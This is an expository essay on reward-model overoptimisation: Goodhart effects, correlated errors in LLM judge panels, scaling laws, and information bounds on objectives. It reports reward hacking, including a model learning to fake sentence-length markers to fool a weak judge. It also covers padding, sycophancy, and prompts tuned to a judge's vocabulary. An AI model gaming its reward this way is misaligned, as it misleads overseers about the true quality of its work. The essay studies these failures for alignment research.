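A model that checks its own work often repeats its mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had produced them. Even after adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six accepted their own errors more readily than the others', with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 50% of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

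When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it still gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. A narrower check helped more. The model identified a visible detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail in the image without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the mistaken acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

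The rates probably do not apply to preference judgements. The models were small and answered factual questions, and they accepted wrong answers much more often on medical images than on general ones. But the result is a good reason not to use a policy as the only judge of its own outputs.

Switching to another company's model removes only part of the shared error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from the majority answer. The study therefore measures how well the models predict human judgements, which is also what a reward model is meant to do.

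The correlation between two judges' errors, φ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. It averaged 0.391. The average of k votes that each have variance σ² and share a correlation φ has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

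For nine judges this is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

Because the judges shared errors, their agreement was much weaker evidence of correctness than it seemed. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli calculated that independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have been right about 94% of the time.

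Many of these questions also divided people, but ambiguity does not explain the result. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. On a separate set of 1,000 preference comparisons, which are closer to what a reward model usually judges, it was worth 2.0 votes. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.44 between two models from the same company and 0.39 between two from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

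Disagreement among the judges still indicated a higher risk of error. The majority was right 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented, compared with 90.9% when all nine agreed. A developer who asked people about all 681 contested questions, out of 1,000, would have found about 251 of the panel's 280 errors and missed the other 29.

Turning the votes of a panel of LLM judges into a reliable probability also takes human judgements. Seven judges that each answer yes or no can produce 128 patterns of votes, and a developer needs past human verdicts to learn what probability each pattern implies. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) found in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* that simpler rules usually did better than a full table of patterns, because most patterns had too few verdicts. A developer can reuse stored verdicts, but only if each pattern still implies the same probability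 as when people gave those verdicts.

### When a model admits that it gamed its reward

One might object that the enormous amount of text used to train a large language model contains much more information about people than the comparisons used to train a reward model. In that text, people explain what they want and complain when they don't get it. When training rewards a trick, the language model may therefore be able to identify it as something nobody wanted.

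OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, on request, follows its answer with a confession, a report on whether the answer complied with its instructions. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all answers on average. Because that total includes answers with no misbehaviour, the share of misbehaviour that went unadmitted is larger.

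In the experiment most relevant to drift, OpenAI trained the model against a deliberately weak judge. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge's scores rose while true accuracy, as measured by a stronger evaluator, fell. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate and eventually disclosed nearly all the model's failures, revealing an error that the reward signal had missed.

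*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training might favour honest confessions even when the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance. Training then favours the trick. A false denial in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission can point to the trick, so the judge can easily verify it. If an admission convinces the judge more than half the time, training favours honesty in the confession.

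This argument works best when the model knows what it did. In the letter example, the model noted in its reasoning that the word counts might not be exact. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the faults it is asked about but leave out those nobody thought to ask about. Many proxy errors are of this kind. If raters rewarded a confident tone because they mistook it for competence, a model that learned the tone may not see it as a fault to confess.

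An admission is useful because it compares two proxies with different histories. The reward model learned from raters' comparisons, while much of the language model's knowledge of people comes from its earlier training on text. Suppose that, on pairs of answers, each gives the wrong verdict a share p of the time, and their errors have correlation φ. Both are wrong on a share p² + φp(1 − p) of the pairs. Their disagreement therefore exposes this share of the reward model's errors:

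(1 − p)(1 − φ)

If a reward model and a second evaluator are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, disagreement between them exposes 80% of the reward model's errors. At the average error correlation Kohli measured, it exposes 49%. Either way, the reward model is right in half of the disagreements, so a developer still needs people to settle them.

Nobody can calculate φ for new outputs without knowing the right verdicts, but there are reasons to expect it to be well above zero. Developers usually build reward models from language models, so both proxies may have learned from much the same text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy towards the reward model's verdicts, and the adjusted policy produces the confession. Both proxies are also based on past opinions, so their verdicts can still match after people have changed their minds.

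## How optimisation enlarges the error

The harder a developer optimises against a reward model, the more its errors matter, because optimisation favours the outputs that the model overrates along with the ones that really are good. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, described four ways in which a measure comes apart from a goal under this pressure:

| Kind | What happens | Example with a reward model |
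|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise | The top-scoring answer is good, but not as good as its score |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds | Longer answers were better in training, and the policy writes answers longer than any in training |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure, or something linked to it, without improving the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, and the policy learns to pad |
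| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the measure | The policy works out what the reward model misjudges and uses it deliberately |

Any of the four kinds of Goodhart effect can make a proxy's scores too optimistic, but the simplest form of the regressional kind never makes the outputs worse.

### Selecting for noise

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably a better player than average, but probably not the best available. The paper classes this as regressional Goodhart because height correlates imperfectly with what the team wants.

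The size of the effect can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose the true values of a policy's outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy's score is the true value plus independent noise with the same distribution. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24. The highest score among 1,000 outputs therefore averages about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.

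The score is the sum of the true value and the noise, which have the same distribution. The score alone gives no reason to think either is larger, so on average each accounts for half of it. The winning output's true value is therefore about 2.3, and noise contributes the other 2.3.

| Outputs drawn | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
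| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the way optimisation enlarges the error to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If the true value has mean μ and variance V, and the noise is independent with mean ν and variance W, and both follow bell curves, then an output with score s has an expected true value of

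μ + (s − μ − ν) × V / (V + W)

If the noise has variance 4 instead of 1, the fraction V / (V + W) falls from a half to a fifth. The best of 1,000 outputs then scores about 7.2 but has an expected true value of only about 1.4. Because the fraction is always positive, a higher score still implies a higher expected true value. Selecting from more outputs therefore increases both the proxy's expected error on the chosen output and that output's expected true value, so a developer in this position has no reason to stop except the cost.

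A developer who knows the variances can also multiply each score by the fraction to get an unbiased estimate, but this doesn't change which output scores highest. Optimisation can lower true quality only if the errors have a different distribution or depend on the output.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare when errors follow a bell curve. A distribution of errors is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x increases. This means that e^(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit for every positive t.

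In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that errors in a proxy can cancel the benefit of selecting for high scores. They assumed that the errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail, with a further technical condition on the tail's shape. Under these assumptions, if a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, their average true value returns to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises.

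Suppose an output's score is its true value plus an error, and the score is 10. If the true value and the error both follow standard bell curves, a true value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10. The result reverses if the true value keeps its bell curve but the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed curve that Kwa and colleagues use as an illustration. A true value of 0 with an error of 10 is then about 20,000 times as likely as the even split. With this kind of error, moderate selection still finds better outputs, but extreme selection finds ordinary outputs that score highly because of large errors.

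*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. In that case, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

A KL penalty does not prevent this. In their proof, Kwa and colleagues make outputs that score above some very high threshold slightly more common. With the same t-distribution, if the policy changes so that one output in 10,000 scores above 100,000, its average score rises from 0 to about 15. The KL divergence is only 0.0024, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2 selection, because almost nothing else has changed. With light-tailed scores, by contrast, a limit on KL also limits the average score. If errors are light-tailed and independent of a true value that has no upper limit, the true value grows without limit as the developer relaxes the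 penalty.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one result on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings and found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The language model was very unlikely to write that string, so producing it 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of 13.4 from the language model and raised the average score by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it could have missed much worse ones.

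If the errors in today's reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain why optimisation against them so often goes wrong. Kwa and colleagues think the likelier reason is that the errors are not independent of true value. They show with an example how little dependence it takes. Suppose the proxy adds noise with variance 4 to outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, and scores all other outputs exactly. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all of the very highest scores go to outputs from the middle of the range, because only they can get a large error. Their true value can't exceed 1, however high the score. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, since the better outputs within that range need less luck to reach a given score.)

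### Search beyond the training data

A more ordinary cause of errors that depend on the output is that reward models learn from a limited range of examples. Suppose an answer x hundred words long has quality 6x − x², and all the training answers were between 100 and 200 words long. Quality rises from 5 to 8 over that range, and the straight line 3x + 2 fits it with an error of at most 0.25.

| Length in words | True quality | Proxy's score |
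|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 | 8 | 8 |
| 300 | 9 | 11 |
| 400 | 8 | 14 |
| 500 | 5 | 17 |

A policy that follows the line improves until its answers reach 300 words, then gets worse while its score keeps rising at the same rate. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the simplified relationship was good enough only where someone had observed it. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself differs in the new region. Their example is a wind gauge that gives low readings above the speed it was designed for.

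Optimising a proxy can also lower true value when the proxy has no measurement error but leaves something out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* considers someone who values happiness x and beauty y equally, so that true value is x + y. Resources are limited, with 2^x + 2^y at most 20 and neither quantity below 0. The proxy measures happiness perfectly and ignores beauty. If both start at 3 and beauty falls only when further happiness requires it, happiness can rise to about 3.6 without reducing beauty, which takes the total from 6 to about 6.6. When happiness reaches 4, beauty has fallen to 2 and the total is back to 6. At the proxy's maximum, beauty is 0, and happiness and the total are both about 4.25.

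Neth uses the example to criticise an earlier claim that this kind of optimisation must eventually do harm. If both quantities start at 2, their total starts at 4 and ends at 4.25. Full optimisation still leaves the total well below its peak, but whether it ends below its starting value depends on how high that value was and how far the neglected quantity can fall.

Causal failures depend on the method of optimisation. Suppose long answers tend to be good because informative answers need more words. Best-of-n chooses among answers that the original policy wrote, so the long ones still tend to be informative. Reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes, and the policy can learn to add words without adding information, which removes the correlation the reward model relied on.

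*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that improved its prompts automatically. One revised prompt adopted the vocabulary an AI judge preferred. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. Wang and colleagues describe padding, sycophancy and invented reasoning as complementary ways for a policy to raise its score.

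Unlike adversarial failures, these cases don't require the policy to intend anything. Gao and colleagues thought that the GPT-3-era models they studied were not capable enough to fail adversarially, and warned that their measurements might stop applying to models that were.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes as optimisation increases. They scored every output with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of using human judges.

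Gao and colleagues used a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to generate pairs of answers to the same prompts. They labelled 100,000 pairs with the gold model, marking the higher-scoring answer in each as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

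The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's score set to zero, two formulas fitted the curves:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α represents the initial benefit of optimisation and β the damage that builds up later. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

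The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = α/2β, and the score returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at e² (about 7.4) times the KL of the peak. The decline can therefore be slow. If best-of-n peaked at n = 64, the whole gain would not disappear until about 890,000 samples per prompt.

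Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal failures, in which answers move outside the range the proxy learned from. They interpret the gap between α and the steeper rise of the proxy's own score as the regressional effect.

More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Training four times on the same comparisons gave no improvement, whereas four times as many comparisons gave a substantial one. (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) relates the number of comparisons to the amount of optimisation they support.)

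In a comparison of two policy sizes, the larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, exploited the proxy at about the same rate as the smaller one. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

At any given KL, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it. The penalty only made training settle at a lower KL, which developers could also achieve by stopping early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

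KL is also a poor way to compare different methods. True quality improved and then declined at much higher KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, since some of the changes reinforcement learning makes to a policy are unrelated to the reward. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached a KL of about 10 before true quality began to fall. Even with a single method, the same KL can have different effects. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested reinforcement learning with no penalty for leaving the starting policy. A model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion.

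KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether it has moved towards the proxy's errors. Wahi illustrates this with three equally common and equally worthless outputs, of which the proxy overrates only the second, by 1 point. The average error starts at 0.33. Raising the first output's share to 70% gives a KL of 0.28 and lowers the average error to 0.15. Raising the second output's share to 40%, mostly by reducing the third's, gives a KL of only 0.013 and raises the average error to 0.40.

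### Evidence from people and from other methods

Gao and colleagues measured how far proxies departed from a gold model, a reward model that served as a convenient substitute for people but had errors of its own. They point out that a mismatch between labels and what people really want is a second source of overoptimisation, which their experiment could not capture. The gold model and the proxies also belonged to the same family of networks, so they may have shared errors that the measurements missed.

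Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They gave high-scoring items more weight within a fixed collection and calculated how the average human rating changed. For small changes, the gain is approximately

A√KL + B × KL

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula. A is √2 times the covariance between the proxy's scores and the human ratings, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. B corrects for the shape of the relationship between scores and ratings, and tends to be negative if people dislike items with extreme scores. In the earlier example with bell-curve noise, A is 1 and B is 0, so true value keeps rising in proportion to √KL.

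Two proxies can correlate equally well with human ratings but have different values of B, so average correlation isn't enough to predict the effect of optimisation. Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest more accurately than they could with A alone. But they tested the formula only up to a KL of 0.10, about half that of best-of-2. The results support the shape of the curve near the start but don't show where human approval would begin to fall.

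The rise and fall also appears in methods without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on human comparisons, making it more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the rejected one, relative to a reference model. The policy acts as its own reward model, and an answer's implied score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

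*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on Reddit summaries. The team trained models of three sizes with seven strengths of KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset. As the constraint loosened, the win rate rose and then fell. With loose constraints, models often did best after seeing 25% of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

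Rafailov and colleagues explain this by noting that the comparisons only loosely constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two human comparisons of the first and second answers, with each preferred once. DPO's training loss is lowest when the policy gives these two answers equal probability. A policy that writes each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged.

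*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that true performance under standard best-of-n selection still rises and then falls as n increases.

### An exact example

Wahi describes a model with only five possible outputs, so readers can follow the whole process. The second column shows each output's share under the starting policy. Proxy A is nearly right about the common outputs but overrates two rare ones, d and e. Proxy B overrates the most common output, a.

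| Output | Share at start | True reward | Proxy A's score | Proxy B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Wahi optimises the policy by multiplying each output's share by e^(λ × score) and rescaling the shares to add up to 100%. This gives the highest possible average score for the KL it uses. The number λ sets the optimisation pressure, with λ = 0 leaving the policy as it was. Under proxy A, the results are:

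| | Start | λ = 6 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a, b, c, d, e | 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5%, 0.5% | 1%, 13%, 55%, 25%, 6% | 0%, 0%, 20%, 47%, 33% |
| Average true reward | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Average score from A | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.15 | 2.66 |
| Pairs that A ranks correctly | 94% | 27% | under 0.1% |

At first the policy replaces the worthless output a with the excellent output c, and true reward more than doubles. Once a is almost gone, the policy can raise the score only by replacing c with d and e, which are worse.

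The last row gives the share of pairs of different sampled outputs that proxy A ranks correctly. It falls from 94% to almost nothing, although A's score for every output stays the same. By the time true reward peaks, A already ranks most pairs wrongly. True reward keeps rising until then because the pairs A still ranks correctly tend to differ more in score and so influence the policy more.

Best-of-n selection follows a similar course. True reward peaks at 0.68 with n = 8, then falls to 0.35 at n = 64 and 0.10 at n = 1,000, by which point the selected output is nearly always e.

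Selecting outputs with proxy B lowers true reward from the start. True reward falls from 0.31 to 0.18 with best-of-2 and to 0.05 with best-of-4, while B's average score rises from 0.75 to 0.85 and then 0.89. This happens because selection favours the worthless output that the policy already wrote half the time, so the policy doesn't have to reach unfamiliar outputs for the harm to occur.

A small test with people would expose B, which ranks only 21% of the original policy's pairs correctly, but proxy A would pass. A's mean absolute error on the original outputs is about 0.05, and output e contributes less than a tenth of that. A test on 100 ordinary outputs would miss e about 61% of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 would select it 99% of the time. Low error on the training distribution therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour after optimisation, because an average gives little weight to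 rare outputs and an optimiser can make them common.

Rafailov and colleagues found that, for DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward model had much relation to the quality of the policy. For IPO, they found a weak relation across models of different sizes and none among models of the same size.

Khalaf and colleagues list four shapes that the curve of true reward can take under best-of-n and similar methods. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They present a theorem that the curve changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. Suppose true reward is 1 for outputs between the top 10% and the top 1% of proxy scores, and also for the top 0.01%, but 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.09 for a single draw, 0.70 for n = 20, 0.10 for n = 1,000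 and almost 1 for n = 100,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if expected true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. This is plausible for many proxies, but confirming it requires judgements on high-scoring outputs.

### Why the proxy's own score hides the decline

A developer who watches only the proxy's score sees steady improvement in every one of these cases. With the method of optimisation in Wahi's model, a small increase in λ changes the two averages at these rates:

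- The average proxy score changes at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy's scores across the policy's current outputs.
- The average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy's scores and the true rewards across the same outputs.

A variance is never negative, so the proxy's average keeps rising as long as the policy produces outputs with different scores, whatever their true rewards. The covariance can be positive or negative. Under proxy A it starts at +0.10, reaches zero near λ = 6 and is negative after that. Under proxy B it starts at −0.03. Calculating the covariance requires the true rewards, which the developer doesn't have.

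The developer can't tell when to stop from the shape of the proxy's curve either. If the true rewards exactly equalled proxy A's scores, the average score would still rise from 0.30 to 0.79 to 0.92, and the developer would be right to continue. A levelling-off in the score is not a reliable signal, because it shows only that the policy is running out of higher-scoring outputs. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy scores kept rising roughly in proportion to √KL after the gold scores had started to fall.

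Comparing runs by their proxy scores can mislead in the same way. At a given KL, the runs that Gao and colleagues trained with a KL penalty reached higher proxy scores than the run without one, but their gold scores were not measurably different. A developer who saw only the proxy scores would have concluded that the penalty produced a better policy.

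## Setting how far to optimise

Because a reward model's score keeps rising after people's approval has peaked, a developer needs other information to decide where to stop. One relevant number is M, the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives how the best achievable improvement depends on M and on K, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. The improvement grows roughly as

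√min(ln M, K)

If K is well below ln M, the policy isn't using all the information in the comparisons, and if K is well above it, the extra movement has no information to guide it. The KL budget should therefore grow in step with ln M, which increases very slowly.

### Where the formula comes from

The derivation assumes a large pool of possible responses whose true values are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share p of the pool is admissible. The starting policy chooses among the admissible responses without regard to their value, so its average true value is μ. Two separate arguments give upper bounds on the gain Δ, the amount by which a trained policy's average true value can exceed μ.

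One argument uses only the KL divergence. If R is the value of the chosen response, a standard inequality says that for any t > 0

tΔ ≤ K + ln E[e^(t(R − μ))]

where E is the average under the starting policy. R follows a bell curve under that policy, so the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other argument uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest of the pool, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed that from always choosing the best admissible response among those compared. On average, at most 2pM of these are admissible. The best of N draws from a bell curve averages at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, so Δ ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where the 1 allows for prompts with no compared response.

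A developer can come close to these limits with a simple plan, which is to pick √(2M) responses and compare every pair to get their full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, the developer can rank 774 responses. If all of them are admissible and the comparisons contain no mistakes, the best is worth about 3.2σ, against an upper limit of 5.2σ. For large M and K, the upper limit is at most about √2 times the value this plan achieves. Noisy comparisons change the constant but not the form.

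The analysis assumes that the developer chooses the pairs in advance. The developer could do better by choosing each pair based on earlier answers. A knockout tournament among 300,001 responses takes 300,000 comparisons and, if every comparison is correct, finds the best response, worth about 4.6σ.

### What ten times more data allows

Ten times as many comparisons support at most about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence (the unit when logarithms are natural), because the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3. Starting from 300,000 comparisons, ln M rises from 12.6 to 14.9, and the achievable gain rises by a factor of √(14.9/12.6), or about 9%. If only one response in a thousand is admissible for each prompt, the upper limit on the gain rises by 17%, but from a lower level.

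A developer can't get the right K from the formula alone, because the result depends on p, a stylised stand-in for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. But p cancels when the developer compares two amounts of data, so once human judgements have located the peak for one amount, the developer can estimate the limit for another. Suppose those judgements show that approval peaks at best-of-64 for a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit would rise by 2.3 nats, to about best-of-640. The plan that compares every pair would raise it by only half as many nats, to about best-of-200.

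In the theorem, the gain in expected true value levels off past the limit but never falls with harder optimisation, because the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each response's value given the data. With real reward models the gain can fall, because they overrate some of the responses that nobody compared.

The team tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them, and labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the winner. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n selection against each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score that any n reached.

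For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten values of M, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √(ln M) line also fit well for the larger proxies, for a softer form of selection that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and after the team added noise that flipped a third of the labels. It accounted for at least 94.7% of the variation in all ten settings.

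A line in ln M fitted almost as well as one in √(ln M), and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The difference has little effect on the decision to collect more data. After the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a further tenfold increase would add 30% as much improvement as the first increase did under the √(ln M) fit, or 37% under the ln M fit.

The advice about K has less support. The fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs. The experiment could not have tested a budget of ln M at the largest M, because ln 300,000 is 12.6 and best-of-8,192 has a KL of only about 8.0. The team also found each peak using gold scores, which a developer doesn't have, and left tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

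### How much a fixed objective has to specify

In the model behind the formula, a response that nobody has compared is on average as good as one from the starting policy, so optimising too far wastes effort but does no damage. This is a fair assumption about answers that a language model would ordinarily write, but a poor one for an agent that can bring about situations nobody has considered, because most possible arrangements of the world are much worse for people than the present one.

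Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, illustrate this with the computer game Minecraft, where players build structures out of blocks. If every block in the game were random, there would almost certainly be no buildings or parks. They measure how bad an agent's performance is against two reference points. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what they get from a simple course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences, such as the random blocks. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

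V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

so η is the share of the gap between the two that the agent has destroyed. In a small worked example of theirs, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 7 has made things worse than having no agent, but has lost only a tenth of the gap. One that achieves 3.9 has lost half.

A lower bound from information theory shows how much a reward function would need to contain to keep a very capable agent from doing this kind of damage. Suppose that the agent knows its environment perfectly and does whatever maximises the expected score from a fixed reward function. The bound depends on three numbers:

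- v is the average true reward that counts as safe, on a scale with a maximum of 1.
- b is the average true reward such an agent would produce if its objective were unrelated to people's preferences, plus half a standard deviation.
- a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible.

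If the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable, the reward function must carry at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about what people want. With v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bracket is 2.33 and the bound is about 2.3 million bits.

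A simple case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, and outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the reward function has to work for all of them. Raising the chance that a group's top outcome is safe from 1% to 50% takes 2.33 bits, so doing this for all million groups takes 2.33 million bits.

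A person's choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so at least 2.3 million comparisons would be needed if they were the only source of information. If each choice is right 84% of the time, as the agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would imply, it carries at most 0.37 bits, and the minimum rises to about 6.4 million comparisons. But 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes. The text used to train a language model contains far more than that, and some of it is about what people want.

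The choice of threshold matters much less than attainability. Suppose the baseline value is 0.6 and the orthogonal value is 0.01. A value of 0.5 then loses only about 17% of the gap between them. If the designer accepts losing half the gap, v falls to 0.305, but the requirement is still about 1.1 million bits. By contrast, if the most attainable outcome can be reached one time in a thousand, 2,300 bits are enough to satisfy the original bound.

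### Whether generalisation removes the problem

The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes. If they were, nothing people said about one outcome would help predict their view of another, yet reward models are useful because they generalise. An extension of the theorem allows for generalisation by sorting outcomes into cells, with rewards identical within a cell and independent between cells. The quantity a then becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell.

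Whether this helps depends on how attainability varies within a cell. Suppose each cell contains 1,000 outcomes and each outcome is attainable one time in a million. If the outcomes in a cell are attainable only together or not at all, the agent can reach the cell only one time in a million, and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one outcome in the cell about one time in a thousand, and the bound falls to 2,300 bits.

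The case for pessimism assumes the first possibility, on the grounds that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. This is plausible for outcomes that differ only in trivial details, but harder to believe for broad cells. A cell such as "the program works and the user is content" covers very many different outcomes, and an agent that can't reach one can often reach another. Since the bound uses the most attainable cell, a single cell that the agent could almost always reach would reduce the requirement to a few bits. The theorem therefore shows that a fixed objective can need an impractical amount of information, but it does not show that objectives for real agents do.

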